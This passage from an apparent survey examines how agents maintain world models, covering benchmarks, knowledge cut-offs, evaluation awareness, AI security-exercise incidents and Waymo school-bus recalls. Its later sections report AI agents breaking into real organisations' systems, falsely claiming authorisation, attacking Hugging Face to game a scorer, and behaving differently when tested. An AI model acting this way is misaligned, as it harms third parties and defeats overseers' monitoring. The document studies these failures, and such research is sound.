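Researchers call this *meta-training*. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether it produces an ideal learner. They trained networks with a memory on prediction tasks and on gambling tasks with unknown odds, all simple enough that the researchers could calculate the ideal behaviour. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal learner, although nobody had programmed Bayes' rule into them. The researchers also fitted a translation between the internal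 states of the two and found that one could approximately simulate the other.

Even an ideal learner depends on its training. If no caretaker in training locked the door on more than 20 per cent of evenings, an ideal learner's estimate of the chance that the door is locked would never exceed 0.2, however many mornings the robot found it locked. The robot would keep trying the door even under a caretaker who locks it nine times in ten.

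In *RMA: Rapid Motor Adaptation for Legged Robots*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) used a similar idea to make a four-legged robot walk on unfamiliar ground. In simulation, the walking policy received a summary of conditions such as friction, load and motor strength. A second network learned to estimate that summary from the robot's recent movements and commands. The real robot had only the estimate, which it revised within a fraction of a second when it stepped onto a slippery surface or took on a load. A robot with this second network can adjust to the floor it is on instead of braking early on every floor.

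The summary doesn't have to identify every condition correctly. The robot can confuse a heavy load with a weak motor without walking any worse if both require the same steps. Qi, Kumar and colleagues applied the method in 2022 to a robot hand that turns objects with its fingertips. In 2023, DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team reported an agent that learned new tasks in a simulated 3D world about as quickly as people did.

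### Mistaking an action for evidence

Agents that learn from records of others' actions can make a mistake that these robots avoid. Suppose a robot trains on the logs of human couriers in a building where the door is locked on half the mornings. The caretaker usually told the couriers whether it was locked, but the logs don't include this. The couriers headed for the door on 95 per cent of unlocked mornings and 5 per cent of locked ones. On the way they passed a spare key on a hook, which takes half a minute to collect, but they rarely took it.

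The robot hears nothing from the caretaker. It picks a first step that a courier in the logs might have taken, and happens to head for the door. Its second step takes it to the hook, where it leaves the key because couriers in the logs who had come this way found the door locked only 5 per cent of the time. But the robot chose its direction without any information about the lock, so the probability that the door is locked is still one half. The trip takes 2.5 minutes on average without the key and 1.5 minutes with it.

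Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this kind of error a *delusion*. Let $h$ be the hidden state of the lock, $a$ an action and $o$ a later observation. An observer who watches an informed courier should calculate

$$P(h \mid a, o) \propto P(h)\,P(a \mid h)\,P(o \mid h, a),$$

because the courier's choice is evidence about the lock. The robot should treat its own choice as an intervention and leave out the middle factor:

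$$P(h \mid do(a), o) \propto P(h)\,P(o \mid h, a).$$

In the example, the middle factor multiplies the odds of an open door by 19. With a sensor that is right 80 per cent of the time, the robot would need three contrary readings to conclude that the door was probably locked. One reading would be enough without the delusion.

More logs wouldn't help, since they all come from informed couriers. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the learner act for itself during training while an expert supplies the right action at each step. On half of all mornings, a courier correcting the robot at the hook would tell it to take the key, so the robot could learn that its own choice of direction isn't evidence. Reinforcement learning should also reduce the problem, because the agent trains on actions it chose without hidden information.

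### Predicting what one action changes

After acting, an agent has to work out what its action changed. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability one step at a time, using 400 examples from 167 simulated software systems. A language model received the system's complete current state, a command, and the code that carries out the command. It had to predict the system's reply and every change to the stored data. The test required no memory, because everything relevant was in the prompt.

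Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were tested without extended reasoning. The table gives the range of their scores for predicting the resulting state exactly.

| Changes caused by the command | Correct resulting states (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100 |
| 1 | 36–72 |
| 2 | 8–28 |
| 3 | 24–36 |
| 4 | 6–30 |
| 5 | 0–4 |
| 6 | 0–8 |
| 7 to 12 | 4–28 |

The first row is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always predicted "no change" would score 100 per cent there. Scores fall in the later rows, a drop Liu and colleagues call a cliff, but they partly recover at the end. Among the commands with seven or more changes, many of those the models got right repeated one simple change, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar.

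The scoring is also strict. Among failures with at least three changes, 23 to 28 per cent included a value, such as a timestamp, that depends on the moment of execution and that nobody could work out from the code. In one example, a command that checked a one-time password changed five fields. Qwen3.5 identified all five and failed only because its timestamp was off by 34 seconds.

Other errors were more basic. In one case, DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted an error message stating that a task was already complete, even though the prompt listed it as "in progress". Extended reasoning raised that model's overall score from 32.5 to 39 per cent, but GPT-5.4's score stayed at 42 per cent.

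The models often predicted the system's reply correctly but got the new state wrong. For four of the seven models, this happened in 50 to 64 per cent of failures with at least three changes. An agent that checked its predictions only against the system's replies would not notice these mistakes. It can avoid many of them if it can look up the new state after each action, as a robot can check whether a door has opened.

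### Keeping track over many steps

In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) built a grid puzzle in which an agent has to discover the rules and cope with changing conditions. The agent must collect three key fragments and leave through a door. It sees only the 5-by-5 area around it, and each cell has up to a 20 per cent chance of being misread.

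By default, the map has only two fragments, so the agent usually has to get another from a hidden cell or a special tile. If the agent has plenty of energy, the tile yields a fragment half the time. If its energy is low and there is a hazard next to the tile, the tile becomes a hazard too. The prompt doesn't include this rule. The "weather" can change every 25 steps, which affects how reliable moves are and how much energy they use. At step 100 the agent's abilities change, so its moves may fail more often or its sensors may use more energy.

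Each model played 50 games on each size of grid. The table gives the percentage it won.

| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 28 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 42 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 40 | 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 22 | 30 |
| Qwen3 (without reasoning) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that the ranking changes between grids because different strategies suit different conditions. But each score comes from 50 games and has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so chance could explain much of the reordering. They also varied one difficulty at a time and found that some noise seemed to help certain models. This is very weak evidence, since each data point came from only five games.

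The puzzle is a less direct test of updating than it seems. Apart from Qwen3's single win, successful games averaged between 23 and 85 steps, so most of them probably ended before the agent's abilities changed at step 100. The game also reported environment changes to the agent, which made them easier to detect. Since the special tiles yield fragments only by chance, even a player who knew every rule would probably lose some games. These models, which all have successors now, often failed under uncertainty, but the results don't show how many of the failures came from an outdated world model.

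Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, measured the model more directly. At each step, they reconstructed the state implied by the agent's log and compared it with the true state. They did this for customer service, household tasks in a text world, research questions and several puzzles. A state had up to seven parts, including the agent's progress, its beliefs about its surroundings and its plan. If $e$ is the weighted distance between the implied and the true state, the fidelity is $F = 1 - e$. With $L = 1$ for a valid action and $L = 0$ for an invalid one, the gap between them is

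$$\Delta = L - F.$$

On GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, the gap was 0.857 at the steps where agents drew intermediate conclusions. Since $L$ can't exceed 1, fidelity at those steps averaged at most 0.143. In the airline customer-service tasks, the gap was between 0.62 and 0.68. Agents therefore kept taking permissible actions while the state implied by their logs was largely incorrect, and a supervisor who checked only whether each action was allowed would have missed the errors.

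Errors also carried into later steps. In a controlled puzzle, Song and Cai varied the length of the chain of earlier results that each step relied on. The average divergence was 0.12 for a chain of one and about 1.9 for chains of two to eight. In retail customer service, errors came in longer bursts than they would have if they were independent.

In the household tasks, agents rarely got stuck in a wrong belief, but they often abandoned correct ones too. They had a 0.97 probability of leaving an incorrect belief state and a 0.82 probability of leaving a correct one. Their problem was unstable beliefs, unlike the delivery robot's frozen estimate.

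These measurements depend on how well the researchers could infer a state from a log. The score also includes the agent's next planned step, so it mixes errors about the environment with disagreements about what to do. Song and Cai don't name the language models they tested, which makes the figures hard to compare with other results.

### Criticality and chaos

Song and Cai interpret their results using theories from physics, including *self-organised criticality*, and this part of the paper is much less convincing. For example, a sandpile that grows grain by grain reaches, without outside adjustment, a state in which the next grain may cause a landslide of almost any size. The landslide sizes then follow a power law, so large landslides are rarer than small ones but no size is typical.

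The agents' bursts of errors don't fit this pattern well. In the shop tasks, a pure power law fitted the burst sizes worse than two alternatives, one of which was a power law with an upper limit. The largest burst grew with the length of the task, but longer tasks allow larger bursts anyway, because a burst can't outlast the task.

The sharpest collapses also came from outside pressure. When the researchers injected stress into a puzzle, the amount of stress almost perfectly distinguished runs that collapsed from those that didn't, scoring 0.979 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. In the shop tasks, where stress occurred naturally, it scored only 0.616 at predicting later failures, and task difficulty predicted them about as well.

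The evidence for "weak chaos" is that errors grew and then levelled off, as any measure of error in a finite task eventually will. For chains of two or more, a power law fit the growth better than an exponential in about two-thirds of cases, but the average difference in fit was very small. Song and Cai concede in their conclusion that the evidence doesn't support a universal or sharply defined critical regime, though their finding that errors cluster and carry forward doesn't depend on one.

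### Revising a model from its mistakes

Zhang and colleagues built WorldEvolver, which gives an agent a separate language model that predicts the result of each action. All weights stay fixed. The system records every action and its result. Before each prediction, it retrieves the five records whose actions share the most words with the proposed action. When a prediction is wrong, a language model writes a general rule to keep the mistake from recurring. The agent sees a prediction only if the predicting model gave its wording a high enough probability.

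The researchers tested prediction in two text worlds, ALFWorld (household tasks) and ScienceWorld (simple experiments). The table gives the percentage of results that the model Gemma-4-26B predicted word for word.

| What the system keeps | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Rules only | 7.5 | 2.7 |
| Records only | 47.2 | 34.7 |
| Records and rules | 52.9 | 51.6 |
| Records and rules, erased before each run | 43.9 | 20.7 |

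The last row separates the effect of memory within a run from that of records kept between runs. Most of the improvement came from the current run in ALFWorld, but from earlier runs in ScienceWorld.

Some of the gain probably comes from matching the game's wording. Without any records, the model matched only 3.6 per cent of results exactly in ALFWorld, but its predictions already scored 68 for similarity in meaning to the true results, compared with 80 when it had records and rules. A few examples show a model how the game phrases its replies, which improves exact matches even if the model already predicted the right event.

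This would help explain why better predictions made so little difference to performance. The next table gives the percentage of tasks that an agent completed in at least one of five attempts, using a standard method that alternates between reasoning and acting.

| | Gemma-4-26B, ALFWorld | Gemma-4-26B, ScienceWorld | GPT-5.4-mini, ALFWorld | GPT-5.4-mini, ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 23.9 | 44.4 | 49.3 | 65.6 |
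| WorldEvolver without the confidence filter | 24.6 | 46.7 | 43.3 | 62.2 |
| WorldEvolver with the filter | 26.1 | 52.2 | 50.8 | 63.3 |

In ALFWorld, the full system raised the number of tasks Gemma completed from 32 to 35 out of 134. The results for GPT-5.4-mini were mixed, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Unfiltered predictions lowered GPT-5.4-mini's success in both environments, so a separate world model can make an agent perform worse, even when that model keeps learning.

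Zhang and colleagues point out that a prediction affects success only if it changes the agent's action, so it doesn't help an agent that ignores it or already expects the right result. A wrong prediction may also do no lasting harm if the agent can see what happened and adjust. Erasing the memory before each task made exact predictions much rarer but lowered task success by only 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points. The agents kept their memory across the five attempts at each task, so they could still learn from earlier failures.

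### Storing experience in records or in weights

Training in advance can produce much more accurate predictions in the same text worlds. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based world models, cites a study in which language models predicted single steps with about 99 per cent accuracy in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. The models were trained on tens of thousands of recorded runs per environment, which an agent new to an environment does not have.

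Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your World Model*, compared two ways of storing the same experience. *Fine-tuning* adjusts a language model's weights on recorded transitions, while retrieval leaves the weights unchanged and puts the five most similar transitions in the prompt. An agent proposed five actions, the world model predicted the result of each, and the agent chose the action whose predicted result it rated highest. The researchers used four language models in five environments, including a shopping website and negotiations with a simulated person.

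Fine-tuning led to higher rewards than retrieval in 15 of the 20 combinations. Retrieval was better with all four models in Chameleon, a game in which players try to identify the one who doesn't know a secret word. In 9 of the 20 combinations, at least one of the two methods did worse than a simple alternative, such as using no world model.

In two environments where the researchers varied the amount of experience, retrieval came close to its best performance with only 40 transitions. Fine-tuning was almost useless with so few, began to work at around 80, and kept improving with more data. This makes retrieval better suited to the first days in a new building, although Ashok and colleagues collected all the experience in advance and didn't test learning during use.

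Retrieval also often failed for a reason unrelated to the language model. The researchers tried each of the 20 most similar records to find the one that led to the best prediction. In the two environments they examined, that record was among the five retrieved less than 70 per cent of the time. Searching first for similar situations and then for similar actions nearly doubled the reward in one text game, from 6.5 to 12.6. Zhang and colleagues had found that matching actions alone worked better than matching the full text of situation and action. Both results suggest that a long description of the situation can obscure the action if the search treats them as one piece of text.

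Ashok and colleagues got the best results by using the methods together, fine-tuning a model to make predictions with retrieved records in its prompt. This approach beat every other method in 17 of the 20 combinations. On average it earned 77 per cent of the reward that perfect predictions would have allowed, compared with 60 per cent for the next best method. As with the meta-trained robots, training had prepared the model to use evidence it would receive later.

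The experiments tested WorldEvolver and the retrieval systems in unfamiliar environments with fixed rules, so the systems never had to discard what they had learned. WorldEvolver can drop a rule, but slowly. Each rule starts with a score of 1, and each observation that contradicts it subtracts 1 divided by the number of rules in memory. With 20 rules, an outdated rule stays in the prompt until 20 observations have contradicted it, and longer if any support it.

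Records can have the same problem. Suppose the delivery robot has 100 records of trying the door under the old caretaker and 10 under the new one, all of which match the present situation equally well. If it retrieves five at random, on average fewer than one will come from the new caretaker's time. The robot would keep predicting an open door even though its memory contains evidence that the building has changed. Favoring recent records would fix this, but the robot would then be slow to readjust if the old caretaker came back.

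## Observations of systems in real use

Outdated records are also a problem for language models in everyday use. Nearly all developers leave a model's weights unchanged after release, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes, so its trained knowledge becomes more outdated the longer the model stays in use.

### Facts that changed after training

Developers usually publish a *knowledge cut-off*, the date when they stopped updating what the model knows. It is only a rough guide, because a model's knowledge can extend a few months past it. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the developer's date with the date the model gives for itself and with one found by testing. For some models, testing finds two such dates, and the table gives the later one.

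| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | 2021 | August 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | December 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Not given | September 2023 | July 2024 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Not given | July 2024 | July 2024 |
| Command A | July 2024 | June 2024 | April 2024 |

Three of these five models estimated their own cut-off at least eight months too early. One likely reason is that people keep writing about a given month for years, so the training data contain relatively little about the last months before the cut-off.

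*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tests knowledge of particular facts. The researchers collected 225 facts, on subjects such as finance, sport and US food and drug regulation, that changed after 16 February 2026. That was the latest cut-off reported for any model they tested. Without search, a model called Luna correctly answered 24 of 103 open questions about such facts, or 23 per cent. It may have guessed some of the answers, and other changes were probably predictable from older information, as one office's locks can be from another's. (The subjects don't include software, where a model may similarly recommend a function that a library has since removed.)

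Questions about facts that have changed provide the clearest evidence available of an outdated model in real use, because researchers know both the old value and the new one. A model that gives the old value has outdated information, not just missing information. Researchers also ask the model whether a claim is accurate, using the old value in one version and the new value in another, to distinguish a model that holds the old value from one that agrees with any claim it is given.

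A search tool can connect a model directly to a changed fact, but only if the model searches, the tool returns a page with the new value, and the model reads that page and relies on it over what it learned in training. Search therefore only partly fixes these errors. *Retrieved but Not Read* focuses on models that fail to use evidence the search has already found. Every model gets the same ten search results for a fact, so the search engine can't explain differences between models. The researchers count how often a model answers without opening any page and how often the pages it cites don't support its answer. They also measure bad citations on facts that didn't change, since a model may cite carelessly even when its knowledge is current.

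*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) connects language models to different search tools to try to separate the model's contribution from the tool's. Google's Gemini models were a special case because their built-in search does not show the results it returns. If Gemini gives an outdated answer, an outsider can't tell whether the search missed the new fact or the model failed to use it. The researchers therefore sent Gemini's searches through an OpenAI model, which made the answers slightly more accurate on average. A score for a model with search thus measures the two together, and a better search tool could raise it without any change in the model.

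Developers sometimes add recent facts to a model's instructions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* cites a report that Anthropic did this for its Claude chatbot. The model's knowledge cut-off was November 2024, but its system prompt included the fact that Donald Trump had been inaugurated in January 2025. A correct answer about who is president would therefore not show whether the model had learned this in training.

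An old cut-off doesn't harm every task. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), GPT-4o correctly judged 80 per cent of claims made after its cut-off, compared with 73 per cent of earlier ones. The gap was even larger for GPT-3.5, a much older model. The later claims may have been easier, and a model can often recognise an implausible rumour without having seen the latest news. Judging such claims is a different task from supplying a value that has changed.

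### Telling a test from real use

Tests before release predict a model's later behaviour less reliably if the model can tell a test from real use and acts differently in each. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) calls the ability to tell them apart *evaluation awareness*. Claude 3 Opus showed an early sign of it when it speculated during one task that somebody had inserted part of the prompt "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

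*EvalDetectBench* describes a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, in which nine leading models judged whether each of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources came from a test. The best score was 0.83, meaning that the model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 83 per cent of the time, where chance would be 50 per cent. For transcripts of agents at work, the best score was 0.95. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), even the best model scored below a simple human baseline.

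These models were answering a direct question, which doesn't show that they would raise it unprompted in the middle of a task. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead trained linear probes on six models' activations. In every model, the best probe separated test prompts from deployment prompts with a score above 0.7. As with other probes, this doesn't show that the model uses the information. The probes may also be detecting differences in style between test and deployment prompts.

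Another method is to count how often a model mentions that it is being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared this rate in the developers' safety tests of a model called Beam with the rate in ordinary use. The two were consistent except in a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. If a model mentions being tested in 2 per cent of tests and 2 per cent of real conversations, its statements have a coupling ratio of zero for this feature, which is what a developer wants here. But the report warns that a model that doesn't mention a test may still be aware of it. And when a model says in ordinary use that it is being tested, it is mistaken unless the user happens to be testing it.

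Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes tests for scheming, in which a model might secretly act against its instructions. Models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and removing that reasoning could increase such actions. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises studies that found weaker effects. Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) found a gap in compliance of more than 1 per cent in only five of 25 models, and Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that statements about being tested had limited effect. Both sets of results could be right, because the effect may depend on the test. Li and colleagues found that models are more sensitive to tests of safety than to tests of ability.

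*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned. References to being tested appeared so often in the model's output that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

### Agents that took real systems for an exercise

In 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security exercises. Their prompts incorrectly stated that they had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) attributed the attacks largely to the models' false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise.

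In September, Anthropic revised this account and disclosed a fourth incident. The company conceded that its claims about what Claude believed had been too strong, since they were based only on Claude's own statements. It had since questioned the models at different points in the recorded runs and replayed parts of those runs with altered evidence.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. One reason it gave was that the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. In later tests, a Claude model argued that certificates on the real internet would carry dates in 2025. Both errors could come from an outdated sense of the present, like that of the models that misjudge their own cut-offs.

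Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, however. Anthropic showed each result from the run in isolation to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly described only 1 per cent that way, treated 72 per cent as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the other 27 per cent. Training had given it a reasonable idea of what the real internet looks like, but it failed to apply this to what it saw during the run.

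The model's answers also depended on when and how the researchers asked. Shortly after it committed to a harmful plan, it acknowledged in about 88 per cent of answers that its actions might affect real systems. Fewer than 200 actions later, it did so in about 15 per cent. In another comparison, it acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of answers normally and in 27 per cent when the question was described as a private note. Describing the question as private didn't change the evidence about the model's surroundings, so the evidence can't explain the increase.

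The replays make it even harder to say which world model guided Mythos 5's actions. At one decision point, adding signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which it said its target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still went ahead about 45 per cent of the time, much as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from continuing by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of replays. Its statements may not have reflected the world model it was acting on, or the possibility of real harm may not have been enough to change its decision. Anthropic also examined the network's activations and found hints of unstated doubt, which it considers inconclusive.

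An internal research model made more effort to find out where it was. It ran tests and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, and it reached the same conclusion in 75 per cent of replays. Copies that saw the same evidence in isolation judged 66 per cent of it to be real, while the model in the original run judged only 31 per cent to be real. The model eventually recognised a real company and stopped, which the July account had presented as encouraging. But in replays from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

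Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When asked, it claimed to have authorisation 75 per cent of the time. It continued to interact with the company's system in about 69 per cent of replays, and in about 67 per cent when researchers added further proof that the company was real. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23 per cent, and nearly all of that interaction was read-only. The error was therefore about permission, which is also a fact about an agent's environment.

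Anthropic later reproduced the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 per cent of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent. The newer models did this only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation. The experiment can't show whether they would have recognised a real system, because measuring coupling requires a comparison between simulated and real systems. A direct comparison would mean exposing real systems to the agents.

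Four incidents are too few to establish how often agents misjudge their surroundings, and Anthropic, which reported them, also built the models. Its first search, of about 141,000 runs, missed the fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity, but an AI model did much of the reviewing, and a model's stated reasoning can mislead an AI reviewer. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50 per cent when it couldn't. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

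METR had already helped to investigate a separate incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports one definite mistake the agents made about their environment. While running, the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym, the set of tasks they were working on, and wrongly expected the automatic scorer to fail them if they had obviously cheated. The information they took from the paper didn't match the scorer they faced. An agent can therefore form a false model from information it gathers during deployment if that information describes something other than its own environment.

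Greenblatt reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. They could have had this reason whether they thought Hugging Face's systems were real or part of the test, and his summary doesn't establish which they believed. Nearly all of the data came from a single week, and OpenAI had defined which period was in scope.

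### A driverless car and a school bus

Driverless cars have a more regular public record, because manufacturers in the United States must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported on 3,067 vehicles. The cars would stop, or begin to stop, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or stop arm out, but some then drove on while the signals were still active.

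The report documents a modelling fault in Waymo's software, which tries to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, a new release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, a car waiting for a bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the way. Earlier releases also tried to keep clear of priority vehicles, but their cars did not move off in this way. School buses hadn't changed, so the new mismatch came from the update to the car's model.

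Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. In October, engineers investigated a rise in similar events, found the cause and wrote a correction, which reached every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The whole process took eight weeks. The correction stopped the software from giving priority to clearing the way over waiting for the bus. As described in the report, this changed how the car acted on its prediction that it was in the way, but may not have changed the prediction itself.

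Engineers therefore passed on the experience of cars on the road to the rest of the fleet through a new release. This is mediated coupling, like selection among trained agents. The report describes no way for an individual car to learn from a bus it had just passed.

Waymo's problem with passing school buses continued after the software correction. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo had written on 5 November about software updates. Some of those five may have involved cars that did not yet have the correction. But CBT News reports another incident on 1 December, when every affected car had the correction.

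A case from 12 January 2026 shows how the same behaviour can have a different cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. It asked a remote human assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. The question suggests that the software was uncertain, but the account doesn't include the software's own estimate. This time a person gave the car false information while it was running, but a witness in the street could not have distinguished this from the earlier fault. The account doesn't yet give a probable cause.

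Waymo reported no collisions from the fault in its recall. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer also said its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. Even if that figure is right, an average over all driving can hide a serious error in a rare situation. The recall report also doesn't show how common the error was, because it leaves out the buses for which Waymo's cars waited correctly.

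It is less clear whether Waymo's later recalls involved faults in the cars' model of their surroundings. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars on faster roads that detected a lane that might be too flooded to cross, but slowed down instead of stopping. The software apparently registered the danger and responded badly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones. It gives the cause as misplaced priority on avoiding other hazards "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone. Only the second would be a fault in that model, and the wording does not establish whether it happened.
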